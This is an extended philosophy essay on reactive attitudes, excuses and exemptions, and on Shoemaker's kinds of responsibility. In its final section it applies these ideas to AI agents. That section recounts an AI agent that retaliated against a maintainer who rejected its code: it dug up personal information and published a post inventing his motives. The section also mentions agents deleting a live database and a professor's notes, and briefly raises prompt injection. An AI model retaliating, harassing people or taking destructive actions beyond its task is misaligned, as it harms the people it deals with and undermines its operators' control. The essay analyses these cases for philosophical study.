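# Excuses, Exemptions and Partial Reactive Attitudes Toward AI

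## Reactive attitudes and Strawson's reasons for withdrawing them

Reactive attitudes are feelings such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, which respond to the good or ill will people show in their actions. The term comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), first given as a British Academy lecture in 1962. On a common reading of the lecture, holding people responsible largely consists in being prone to such feelings toward them. Much of the lecture concerns when these feelings subside, as when someone learns that an injury was an accident or that a very young child caused it. Later philosophers have asked whether a person can be open to some reactive attitudes but not others. The same question arises about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which talk and act in some of the ways people do but do not fit easily into the category of either persons or ordinary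 objects.

Strawson wrote mostly about language, logic and metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he joked that he would turn to moral philosophy only when his powers were waning, yet "Freedom and Resentment" is perhaps now his most famous paper. Its official topic was determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Strawson concluded that accepting this thesis would not and should not lead people to give up their reactive attitudes. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, cite Joseph Butler's *On Resentment* (1726) and Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) as precedents for his interest in resentment.

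### The trodden hand

Strawson began with what he called a commonplace: people care a great deal about others' attitudes toward them, and much of what they feel depends on what they take those attitudes to be. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt or a wish to injure you. But in the second case you will ordinarily feel "a kind and degree of resentment" that you would not feel in the first. Since the pain is the same in both, the resentment must be a response to something else, which Strawson identified as the quality of the other person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that the action expresses.

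Gratitude is likewise reasonable if somebody helps you because they wish you well. If the benefit was a side effect of some other plan, and they perhaps even regret that you benefited, you are just as well off but have nobody to thank. With a deliberate insult, the attitude it shows may be the only injury.

Strawson saw behind these feelings a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, though the form it should take differs between a lover, a colleague and a stranger on a bus. He tied the demand closely to the feelings: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." On this view, someone who could never resent being ignored would not really be demanding regard from anyone.

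The demand extends beyond one's own case. People feel resentment at ill will toward themselves, indignation at ill will toward others, and guilt or remorse at their own conduct toward others. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, accordingly defines the whole class by the qualities of will that people show toward each other and toward themselves. Strawson thought that the three sorts are connected in human nature. He called a person who resented every slight to himself but never felt indignation for anyone else a kind of moral solipsist, and doubted that such a person was more than a conceptual possibility.

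People can have one of these attitudes when it isn't fitting. An attitude is fitting when its object has the features that the attitude responds to, as fear fits something dangerous. Resentment toward someone who stepped on your hand by accident is unfitting, even if showing it would teach them to watch where they step. Strawson knew that people often get this wrong, and called the reactive attitudes "a prime realm of self-deception". *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on blame for robots' errors, reports the philosopher Kate Manne's further worry that such attitudes often follow differences of power and keep vulnerable groups in line, when they ought to follow moral judgement. So the fact that many people resent something is only weak evidence that it is a fitting target of resentment.

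### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson sorted the pleas that soften or remove resentment into two groups. Philosophers now call them excuses and exemptions, though the labels come from the later literature, as De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, points out. (Usage varies a little. McKenna and Russell speak of both groups as excuses.)

The first group contains pleas such as "He didn't mean to", "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". The agent may have been ignorant of the harm, lost his balance, or caused the harm reluctantly for a reason good enough to override his reluctance. Strawson holds that all these pleas still present him as a fully responsible agent. The demand for regard applied to him all along, and he met it, or at least did not flout it. The plea changes how the victim sees that one injury and removes one attitude toward it.

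An excuse leaves our other attitudes toward the person in place. If a man is pushed and falls on your hand, then laughs at your bruises, you may resent the laugh. If he was coming to help you when he fell, you may still be grateful for that. Strawson stressed that offering and accepting excuses is part of ordinary relationships, since things go wrong between people and they need to explain themselves.

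Pleas of the second group change how one sees the agent, and Strawson divided them again. Some are temporary, such as "He wasn't himself", that he had recently been under severe strain, or that he was following a hypnotist's instructions. Strawson spent only a few lines on these. He granted that "He wasn't himself" makes no literal sense, but proposed taking it seriously. On his view, we do not resent the man we know for what he did when he was, so to speak, somebody else, "or at least we shall feel less". Strawson did not develop this qualification, but it allows for resentment that lessens without disappearing.

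The other pleas in this group concern lasting conditions, and Strawson thought them far more important: "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". In these cases the circumstances were normal and the agent was himself, but his psychology is abnormal or his moral development is incomplete. The wording dates from 1962. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a conference talk, objects to the categories as well as the wording, arguing that they are based on treating neurotypical adults as the only or standard case of a responsible being.

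Exemptions, unlike excuses, can apply even when the agent bore ill will. A three-year-old who bites his sister in a rage may want very much to hurt her. Someone who says "He's only a child" can admit this, whereas someone who says "He didn't know" is denying any ill will. Strawson argues that resentment should still lapse because the agent is incapacitated "in some or all respects for ordinary inter-personal relationships". The agent's picture of the world may be a delusion, or his behaviour may make sense only in terms of purposes he is unaware of. Or he may lack a moral sense, by which Strawson meant that he is not susceptible to guilt or remorse. A child has yet to develop the relevant capacities.

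Excuses and exemptions therefore need different evidence and differ in how much they cover. An excuse depends on the details of an incident, such as what the agent knew or who pushed whom. It removes one reactive attitude on that occasion and has no bearing on the next incident. An exemption depends on facts about the agent, and a standing exemption applies to everything the agent does within its scope, so it suspends the reactive attitudes toward that agent generally.

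### The participant and objective stances

When we excuse someone, we keep what philosophers call the participant stance, in which we relate to people as parties to ordinary human relationships, and so as open to resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. When someone has a standing exemption, we tend to take the objective stance and regard them as a being to understand, manage, treat or train. Strawson's own list includes seeing the other as "an object of social policy" and as something to take precautionary account of.

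The objective stance can include strong feelings. Strawson allowed repulsion, fear, pity and even love, "though not all kinds of love", but ruled out resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger and the love that two adults feel for each other. A nurse may be frightened of a delirious patient who lashes out, and feel sorry for him too, without resenting him.

Strawson also thought that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight him but not quarrel with him, and you can talk to him and even negotiate with him but not reason with him. At most you can pretend to quarrel or reason. Sommers, in *The Objective Attitude*, objects that Strawson gives little or no argument for this. An argument might begin with the fact that negotiating requires only a guess about what the other party will do in return for an offer, while reasoning with someone means treating what they say as possibly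 right, and as something they should defend if it looks wrong. That difference seems real, but it hardly shows that a person could not do both in the same conversation.

Sommers allows more into the objective stance than Strawson did. He imagines a woman, Sally, who tries to take the stance toward everyone, permanently. She can still disapprove of what people do, love her friends for who they are, and recoil from cruelty because of the suffering it causes. She can even be furious when a burglar empties her house, much as she might be furious at a tree that fell on it. But she gives up resentment. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Sommers takes the stance to involve only the denial that anyone deserves praise or blame, and leaves out the managing and training that Strawson included. Strawson also excluded anger, but the word covers both fury at a bad event and blame toward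 whoever caused it. Only the blame seems out of place in the objective stance.

People also take up the objective stance toward healthy adults. Strawson says they may do so to escape "the strains of involvement", to help with policy, or out of curiosity, though he thought nobody could keep it up for long. Taking the stance toward people, as an exhausted manager might toward a whole department, therefore does not prove that they are exempt.

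### Parents, analysts and the cases in between

Strawson did not treat the two stances as a strict either/or choice. When he first set them out, he warned that he was dealing in "crude dichotomies" and added that, though profoundly opposed, they are not altogether exclusive of each other, even toward the same person in the same situation. Later in the lecture he called the contrast "as grossly crude as it is central" and described two relationships that fit neither side.

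One is the relationship of parents to young children. Strawson wrote that parents cannot take either attitude in a pure form, because children are increasingly capable of having, and being the objects of, the full range of human and moral attitudes, but are "not yet truly ...". Parents' treatment of the child is therefore a compromise that keeps shifting away from objectivity. A parent who scolds a toddler for snatching a toy is partly training the toddler and partly rehearsing a reproach that the parent will one day mean in earnest. Such rehearsals, Strawson wrote, "insensibly modulate towards true performances". He also observed that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

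The other is the psychoanalyst's relationship to a patient, which he introduced as "a very different matter". The analyst sets aside ordinary moral reactions and treats an insult from the patient, for example, as something to interpret. But the aim of the treatment is for the patient's behaviour to make sense in terms of conscious purposes, and for nobody to need to set such reactions aside any longer. This aim strains the analyst's objectivity, and Strawson spoke here of the "suspension, or half-suspension, of ordinary moral attitudes".

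Strawson used the word half-suspension only this once and gave no theory of it. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, applies it to parents as well, and takes half-suspended attitudes to occupy various midpoints between full involvement and full objectivity. Carty also distinguishes the two examples. The child moves gradually all the way from one stance to the other. The analyst's mixture is more localised, in that the analyst takes an objective attitude but must also treat the patient as a responsible agent who can, with guidance, change his own behaviour. This seems right as a reading of Strawson, who says that the cases are very different. But it suggests that "midpoint" may be too simple a word for both, since a mixture of two attitudes need not be a point on a scale between them.

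An attitude toward someone can be partial in degree or in kind. It is partial in degree when all the ordinary attitudes are fitting, but in a weaker form. A father may resent his nine-year-old for breaking a promise, though less than he would resent his brother for the same thing. Strawson's remark that we shall "feel less" toward the man who was not himself is about degree, as is most of what he wrote about parents. An attitude is partial in kind when only some of the ordinary attitudes are fitting. Strawson left room for this when he described exempt people as incapacitated in "some or all" respects. Someone incapacitated in only some respects would presumably remain a fitting target of the attitudes that depend on their remaining capacities.

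Hypothetical scores help to distinguish the two kinds of partial exemption. We can give each reactive attitude a number from 0 to 1 for how far a given agent is a fitting target of it. An ordinary adult scores 1 for both gratitude and resentment, and a wholly exempt agent scores 0 for both. An agent who scores 0.5 for both has the same average as one who scores 1 for gratitude and 0 for resentment, and one might call either of them half responsible. But mild resentment is fitting when the first agent does wrong, and none is fitting when the second does. Nobody can measure such numbers, and philosophers dispute whether human feelings come in fine enough degrees to match small differences between agents. Still, an argument for one kind of partial exemption does not establish the other, because the first agent has the relevant capacities in a less developed form, while the second lacks one capacity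 altogether and has another intact.

Strawson held that whatever leads people to stop resenting how an agent treats them also leads them to stop being indignant at how it treats others. This does not rule out partiality in kind, because resentment and indignation respond to the same fault, a lack of regard, and differ only in who suffers from it. Even if they lapse together, a low opinion of the agent's character, for instance, may remain. The philosopher David Shoemaker later made a similar division within responsibility itself, distinguishing three kinds and allowing that a person can be responsible in one way but not another.

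Strawson allowed that only part of someone's behaviour might be unintelligible in terms of conscious purposes, so an exemption might cover only some of an agent's conduct. A man who compulsively checks locks, for example, might be exempt for the checking but responsible for the rest of his conduct. One can still ask whether reactive attitudes toward the exempt conduct are suspended completely and, if not, whether the suspension is partial in degree or in kind.

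### Machines that converse and act

Older machines gave little reason to ask these questions. People curse a computer for crashing, but, as Sommers remarks, on reflection they consider resentment inappropriate. Large language models, the programs behind present-day conversational AI, make that judgement harder because they answer back and can produce reasons and moral arguments on request. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people bring affection, vulnerability and distress to such systems and form relationships with them that resemble attachment, but only the user feels any emotion. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly argues that a model can generate a sophisticated moral argument without endorsing it or recognising its conclusion as binding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves more open, treating the inference from human-like behaviour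 to understanding or moral competence as a separate question for each capacity.

If the capacities do need to be examined separately, a machine might be a fitting target of one reactive attitude but not another, as some people are. But Strawson's pleas concern human beings, and a standing exemption sets an adult apart from relationships in which other adults ordinarily take part. A machine starts outside those relationships, so anyone who would direct a reactive attitude at it has to justify doing so. That users feel such attitudes in conversation is not enough to justify them.

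## Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility and the people who have only some of them

Anyone who thinks a person can be a fitting target of some reactive attitudes but not others needs to say which attitudes go together and which capacities each group depends on. Gary Watson proposed an influential division in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). We sometimes judge a person cowardly or generous because we think their conduct expresses what they are like. Watson called this aretaic appraisal, after the Greek word for virtue, and called the corresponding kind of responsibility attributability. The second kind, accountability, involves more than this appraisal, because holding someone accountable means applying moral demands to them and regarding resentment or indignation as appropriate if they flout those demands.

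The two don't always occur together, even in ordinary adults, since you may think a neighbour vain without thinking that he owes anyone an apology for it. Talbert (2021) explains in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that Watson later applied the distinction to psychopaths. Watson thought that psychopaths can reflect on what they do and stand behind it, which makes them "not just dangerous but cruel", but that they lack the capacity for mutual recognition without which moral demands on them make no sense. On his view, we can judge a psychopath to be cruel, but resentment is inappropriate.

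### Character, judgement and regard

Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that there are three kinds of responsibility. He criticized a theory put forward by T. M. Scanlon and others, which he thought conflated attributability with answerability and neglected accountability. His book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) applied the three-part theory to what he calls marginal agents, people who seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

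Shoemaker (2018) writes in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* that many of us are ambivalent about people with conditions such as autism, dementia or psychopathy, while most theories place them either wholly inside or wholly outside the community of responsible agents. The book starts from this ambivalence. He traces the difficulty to Strawson's notion of quality of will, in which interpreters have taken "will" to mean character, judgement or regard for others. Shoemaker keeps all three meanings and assigns a different set of feelings to each. Ambivalence alone would only weakly support this theory, since people may have mixed feelings because they are unsure of the facts. The theory depends more on his account of what each feeling responds to.

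Attributability concerns character, which for Shoemaker consists of a person's cares (their emotional dispositions) and commitments (what they take to be worthwhile). The typical responses are disdain and admiration, and admiration includes a wish to be like the person. Both fit only conduct that expresses those cares and commitments. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of a normally considerate partner who snaps at you after a stressful time at work. Disdain would be unfitting, because the outburst doesn't reflect what the partner stands for. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker says much the same about purely compulsive behaviour, and thinks that animals and very young children may have no character in this sense. But he doesn't think that having a character requires the ability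 to recognise moral reasons.

For answerability, which concerns judgement, Shoemaker starts from regret. Regret is the painful thought that one decided badly, and it disposes a person to decide differently in future. It makes sense only for someone who could have seen a reason for the alternative. So when we ask people to answer for what they did, we are asking why they did it instead of not doing it. Someone who has no access to any reasons against an act can't answer that question, so disapproval, disappointment and other people's other counterparts to regret are not fitting responses to that person.

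Accountability concerns regard, or how seriously one takes other people. The typical responses are gratitude and what Shoemaker calls agential anger, the emotional part of resentment and indignation. Unlike fury at a bad event, agential anger aims to communicate. The angry person wants the offender to take up their point of view and acknowledge the slight. (Shoemaker speaks of slights rather than wrongs because he thinks that anger can be apt even when the conduct was not morally wrong.)

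| Kind | What it assesses | Capacity it needs | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Cares and commitments that conduct can express | Admiration and disdain |
| Answerability | Judgement | Seeing reasons against an act and weighing them with the reasons for it | Pride and regret, or approval and disapproval from others |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Empathy | Gratitude and anger |

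On Shoemaker's account, accountability requires empathy because an agent without it cannot take others seriously in the way that regard requires, and cannot understand what an angry victim is demanding. In the précis, Shoemaker says that regard depends on both cognitive and emotional empathy. But the definition that Talbert quotes from the book has an "or" between the ability to see facts about another person's point of view as possible reasons and the ability to come to feel what that person feels. So it is unclear how much empathy someone can lack and still be accountable.

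Shoemaker holds that the three kinds of responsibility are independent of each other. For example, someone who knocks off a stranger's hat on a whim may show a lack of regard without revealing anything about his character. He is then accountable for something that is not attributable to him. The three kinds give eight possible combinations. An ordinary adult has all three, and a wholly exempt agent has none. In the other six combinations, the agent is partially exempt, meaning exempt from some kinds of responsibility but not others.

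### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a clinical construct that psychologists usually measure with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. Its traits include superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and a severe lack of empathy, remorse and guilt. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says that less than one percent of the general population are psychopaths, but adds that psychopathy is a continuum with a conventional cut-off. Philosophers mostly discuss the extreme end. In *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, Shoemaker (2022) specifies that he means people who have no empathy at all, and Talbert discusses an idealised psychopath who is generally rational but cannot see another's pain as a reason to stop, so their conclusions may not apply to everyone with the diagnosis.

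Under Shoemaker's 2015 theory, the psychopath is a fitting target of disdain because he has cares and commitments, and his cruelty expresses them. He can't recognise the moral case against cruelty, but attributability doesn't require moral competence.

On Shoemaker's theory, a psychopath is not accountable. Shoemaker describes someone for whom a victim's pain is one more boring fact, like the width of a smudge on a windshield. In agential anger, we demand that an offender appreciate what he has done to someone. A psychopath can learn that you are angry and work out what you will do about it, but he can't appreciate the harm as you demand. Shoemaker therefore sees "no communicative point to blaming them". Gratitude doesn't apply either, because both anger and gratitude are responses to regard. If a psychopath does you a favour, you may be glad of it and may even admire something about him,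 but on Shoemaker's account he has shown no regard for you to be grateful for.

Whether psychopaths are answerable is less clear. The précis counts them as answerable and says that pride and regret may be fully appropriate for them. Talbert's account of the book is weaker: psychopaths feel regret only in an attenuated sense, and are not open to disapproval for ignoring other people's interests, insofar as they can't see those interests as reasons. Both can be true if answerability varies with the type of reason. A psychopath who robs a shop for beer might then have to answer for choosing a shop with cameras, but not for giving no weight to the cashier's terror. He may not be answerable even for the choice of shop, since Shoemaker thinks that extreme psychopaths are wildly imprudent because they lack empathy for themselves as well, and do not see their own future interests as mattering.

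Talbert points out that it sounds odd to say we may disdain a psychopath for cruelty but not disapprove of it. He suspects that Shoemaker would not argue over the word "disapprove", since Shoemaker is interested in the feelings that respond to a competent person's judgement, whatever we call them.

Shoemaker bases his claim that psychopaths do not find even their own pursuits valuable on clinical descriptions such as Hervey Cleckley's. He also draws on the philosopher Jonathan Glover's interviews with violent patients at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England. These patients had antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy. Glover found that they cared mostly about superficial things and had only a weak sense of what kind of person they wanted to be. Many described childhoods of abuse and humiliation. Interviews like these help explain how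 such people see their lives, but they can't establish that anyone lacks a capacity, particularly when the interviewees may be skilled liars.

Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid that problem with a test that is hard to fake, although Shoemaker does not rely on it. They gave prisoners a priming task, which measures whether a word such as "murder" automatically triggers a negative response in under a second. Prisoners who scored low on psychopathy had this response. In high scorers it was much smaller or absent, though they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and agrees with Shoemaker that they are attributable but not accountable. The experiment supports this with a different kind of evidence, since it measured automatic responses to words rather than empathy.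 However, a weaker response among high scorers as a group does not show that any individual lacks the capacity altogether.

### Intellectual disability, autism, dementia and depression

According to Shoemaker, adults with mild intellectual disabilities have nearly the opposite profile to psychopaths. Many have difficulty weighing reasons against each other, so disapproval of their poor moral judgement may not be fully fitting. But they have cares and commitments, and they can empathise. If such a man hurts a friend, the friend can fittingly be angry and want him to "feel what he has done", because that takes empathy rather than the ability to assess an argument. He is also a fitting target of gratitude. This would be hard to explain if moral reasoning were the core of all responsibility. Shoemaker's verdict seems right, and this case is better evidence for separate kinds of responsibility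 than the case of the psychopath, because few people would doubt that such a man can be hurtful or kind.

Shoemaker has changed his mind about whether autistic people are accountable. In the book and the précis, he classes high-functioning autistic people, like psychopaths, as attributable and answerable but not accountable, though for different reasons. In the précis he says that some autistic people can decide well once they have all the facts, but find some facts hard to recognise, especially when they have to read other people. In his 2022 chapter he draws on autobiographical writing and argues that autistic people are already accountable, if in non-standard ways. One of his sources, Jim Sinclair, told parents that a child who does not respond as they expect may not share their system of signals. Others describe valuing calm, personal space and familiar routines, as many non-autistic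 people do. Shoemaker concludes that exempting autistic people is "off the table".

The later view is more plausible, because failing to notice that a guest is upset differs from not caring that she is. An autistic host who misses the signs has an excuse on that occasion, of the "He didn't know" type, and he may be mortified when someone tells him. Nothing in this suggests that he can't regard others or understand a complaint. The psychopath Shoemaker describes, by contrast, has all the relevant information and is unmoved by it.

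A person with dementia may keep their character longer than their judgement. Shoemaker observes that people in the moderate to late stages of Alzheimer's disease seem unable to make good decisions about their futures, but may still be kind and can show it in what they do. So it can still be fitting to admire someone even when it would be pointless to ask them for reasons.

Depression mostly affects motivation and feeling, and people tend to expect less of a depressed friend in those respects. They may not expect her to come to a party but still expect her not to lie to them. Shoemaker calls this a local exemption and thinks that very few people are exempt in every respect. But he cites clinical studies in which depressed people held themselves accountable for their failures of motivation and felt guilty about them, which tends to deepen the depression. These people do not see themselves as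 exempt, but their guilt may not be fitting, and Shoemaker accepts that people can be wrong about whether their conduct is attributable to them.

Shoemaker argues that exemption can also harm the exempted person by cutting them off from affection and recognition, and notes that Glover's violent patients had often lacked recognition since childhood. Strawson had tied exemption to incapacity for ordinary relationships, but in 2022 Shoemaker separated the two. He now thinks that most of the attitudes that make up ordinary relationships, such as love, amusement, shared grief and wanting someone to succeed, are not responses to accountable agency at all. We can therefore withhold resentment from someone without becoming distant.

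He illustrates this with Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two teenagers and then calmly ate the food they had bought. Readers who learn of the beatings and sexual assaults in Harris's childhood tend to feel sympathy alongside their outrage. Shoemaker sees no conflict between the two, because the sympathy belongs to human relationships and the outrage to accountability. The outrage weakens because Harris's sense of who he was was so badly damaged. This adds an exemption in degree to a theory that mostly concerns exemptions in kind.

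### The case for a single kind of responsibility

Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert reject Shoemaker's division and accept only one kind of responsibility, though they name it differently. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) describe both as holding that attributability is the only kind. But in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's article of the same title, Smith (2012) calls the one kind answerability and says that what Shoemaker calls attributability is not responsibility at all. Smith and Talbert still agree that if conduct reflects a person's own judgements about reasons, the person is open in principle to the whole range of moral responses, from a low opinion to resentment.

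Smith argues that moral criticism always includes at least an implicit demand that people justify themselves. Such criticism therefore makes sense only for things that reflect their judgement, which is why nobody is responsible for their height. Shoemaker had offered the counterexample of a mother who can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him worthless. Her love seems to express who she is, although she may have no reasons to give for it. Smith replies that the mother probably has reasons, such as their shared history, since a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel this way. But a shared history could cause the love without being the mother's reason for it, and Smith admits she sees no way to settle such cases.

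Smith's argument about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is better. In 2011 Shoemaker connected attributability to whatever explains a person's motives and attitudes in moral matters. OCD explains many of these motives and attitudes, but we don't hold people responsible for having it. Smith imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then takes it back on hearing that Joe has severe OCD. She concludes that we call people cowards only if we think they are answerable. Shoemaker's book allows another explanation for taking it back, that compulsion kept Joe at home and so his absence didn't express what he cares about. The two explanations give different results when a person identifies with an obsession, as in scrupulosity, an obsessive concern with doing right. Shoemaker allows that such conduct can be attributable, whereas Smith says the required connection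 to a person's judgements is missing in genuine phobias and similar disorders.

Smith also disputes Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability. Shoemaker describes a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, which quietly disappoints her. In a second version, George has several affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Smith thinks the affairs are a more serious failing than the flowers, but that George is responsible for both in the same way. She points out that Martha could lose her temper over the flowers too, even if George were no different. This seems correct, but George can judge and empathise as well as anyone, so his case can't test whether the two kinds of responsibility are separate. An argument that they are has to rest on people who have lost one capacity and kept the other.

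### Resentment toward a psychopath

Talbert argues that a psychopath who hurts you has judged, at least implicitly, that your pain is no reason to refrain, and that this is contempt enough to make resentment fitting. He asks readers to imagine two people who knowingly injure you to get something they want, without stopping to think whether it is justified. One is a psychopath, and the other is an ordinary wrongdoer who could have seen that the act was wrong but didn't. They knew the same facts and acted from the same motives, so Talbert does not see how a capacity that the ordinary wrongdoer never used could make resentment fitting toward only one of them. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) makes a more general complaint, that the competence requirements Shoemaker uses to distinguish the kinds of responsibility are less well motivated than Shoemaker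 supposes.

Talbert thinks a being can act on reasons without being open to resentment. His example is Psychlops, a creature Watson invented, whose practical judgements all concern what tastes good. If Psychlops eats you, it has in some sense judged that your death doesn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Talbert says psychopaths are different because they weigh many sorts of reasons, live among us as colleagues and relatives, and can oppose someone's interests just because they are that person's interests. He does not say how sophisticated a being must be to be open to resentment.

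Shoemaker's reply in the book depends on his account of anger. If an angry person is demanding acknowledgement, the anger is apt only toward someone who could give it. Talbert objects that people are fittingly angry at the dead, and at committed torturers and Mafiosi who will never listen. Shoemaker can answer that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead have no capacities, so he would have to say that they could have acknowledged the slight at the time. This condition is reasonable but gives up part of the original rationale, because nobody angry at a dead man can expect acknowledgement from him.

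In 2022 Shoemaker gave a different reply, based on fairness. He suggested that extreme psychopaths can't really care about anything and so seem to have no moral identity, meaning an ideal of the kind of person one wants to be. In that case their conduct seems to manifest a disorder rather than an identity, and it would be unfair to blame them for it. This reply may exempt them from too much to fit the 2015 theory. If extreme psychopaths care about nothing, they have little of what Shoemaker counts as character, and it is hard to see how even cruelty could be attributable to them.

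Dana Nelkin, whose work Talbert is answering, holds that psychopaths are not responsible in either of Watson's senses. She imagines what Talbert calls a pro-social psychopath, who helps people have a good time because he enjoys seeing it, but never acts for their sake. Nelkin thinks we would not call him kind, and that by the same reasoning we should not call the ordinary psychopath cruel. Talbert replies that something like gratitude would not be out of place toward the pro-social psychopath. Someone who helps you and says "It was my pleasure" still deserves your thanks, even if it's true. But we usually assume that person also cared about us, so the comparison supports Talbert only modestly.

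If Smith and Talbert are right, there is no attributability without accountability. Whatever made disdain for a psychopath's cruelty fitting would make resentment fitting too, and he would be fully blameworthy. If Nelkin is right, neither response to him would be fitting. Either way, we would lose the main human model for judging a machine's character without resenting the machine. *Competence, Attributability, and Blame* takes another position, combining the claim that attributability is not a face of responsibility with the conclusion that psychopaths are not morally blameworthy. A review of the collection *Being Amoral* questions Talbert's move from resentment to moral blame, on the ground that general rationality may not be enough for moral responsibility in someone to whom moral reasons are unavailable.

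Talbert offers a fallback position that narrows the dispute. Even if resentment is fitting only toward people capable of moral understanding, he thinks a closely related emotion would still fit the psychopath. This emotion responds simply to the fact that a rational agent has deliberately and unjustifiably set himself against us. Shoemaker could accept most of this and still deny that psychopaths are accountable in his sense, but he would have to add a response that is more heated than disdain and does not demand acknowledgement.

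Smith's challenge is harder to accommodate because she denies that we can appraise anyone's character without treating them as answerable. The woman with advanced dementia who is still kind to her visitors may be the best counterexample. Her visitors would not ask her to justify her kindness, but they do not seem mistaken to admire her for it. Smith could say that they are only describing a pleasant temperament, as one might call a dog gentle. Most people who know someone like this would probably say they mean more than that, especially if she was kind all her life.

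## Which of Strawson's pleas fits an AI system

Strawson's pleas concern either what happened on a particular occasion or the person who acted, so it helps to apply them to a real case. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer investigated the incident and wrote about it at length, and the person running the agent later also gave an account.

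### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that coding agents had caused a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes. An agent called MJ Rathbun nevertheless submitted a small change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine.

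The agent searched the internet for personal information about Shambaugh, wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words, and linked to it in the discussion of its code. In a passage Shambaugh quotes, the agent guessed at his motive, writing "It threatened him" and suggesting that seeing an AI do such work had made him doubt his own value. The agent later published an apology.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, newly released software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on their computers and online. The personality is set in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. About a week later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent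 acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

Two better-known incidents are easier cases because they look like accidents. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a software company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, according to Nolan's (2025) *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The attack on Shambaugh looks like ill will, so it is a better test of pleas meant to show that ill will was absent or doesn't count.

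### "It didn't know" and "It was pushed"

A plea of ignorance would be true if the agent lacked some fact that would have changed what it did. One plausible candidate is the purpose of the task. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains that he wrote up the task to give beginners an easy way into the project, and that this took him longer than making the change himself would have. If the agent had no access to that explanation when it wrote the post, it had some excuse for calling the rejection unfair.

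This excuse doesn't cover the rest of what the agent did. A human beginner who misunderstood the rejection might be forgiven for complaining, but not for looking into a stranger's life and publishing made-up motives. To excuse those acts, one would have to say that the agent didn't know either that its claims were unfounded or that such a post could hurt someone. The first is possible, since the post contained obvious factual errors of the sort language models often produce. The second is harder to believe of a system that could write such an effective attack. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

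Someone could in principle test a plea of ignorance for a program by supplying the missing fact, running the same situation many times and counting how often the attack recurred. Nobody can do this with a man who trod on your hand. It would be difficult with this agent because the operator switched between models from several companies and there is no public log of what the agent did outside GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

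"It was pushed" would be true if someone else's instructions had produced the attack. They might have come from the operator, or from a stranger who planted them in a web page that the agent read (prompt injection). But an instruction is not much like a shove, because a man who is shoved off balance makes no decision, whereas an agent told to attack someone still has to work out what to write. We don't usually excuse a columnist who writes a smear because an editor asked for one. Shambaugh similarly says that even if a human prompted the attack, the agent was "more than willing" to carry it out. He expects that ChatGPT or Claude would have refused the same request on their own websites.

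So the instruction excuses the agent only with a further claim. If a stranger planted the text and the agent thought it came from its operator, the plea is one of ignorance, and it may be a good one. If the claim is that the agent could never refuse any instruction, the plea would be an exemption, because it concerns the agent's capacities in general.

### "It wasn't itself"

Strawson's temporary exemptions apply only if the person has a usual self and the conduct departed from it. In an AI system, the closest parallel to such a departure is a persona, a character that a user or operator gives the system through written instructions. The plea would be true if the persona had produced behaviour foreign to whatever the system normally is.

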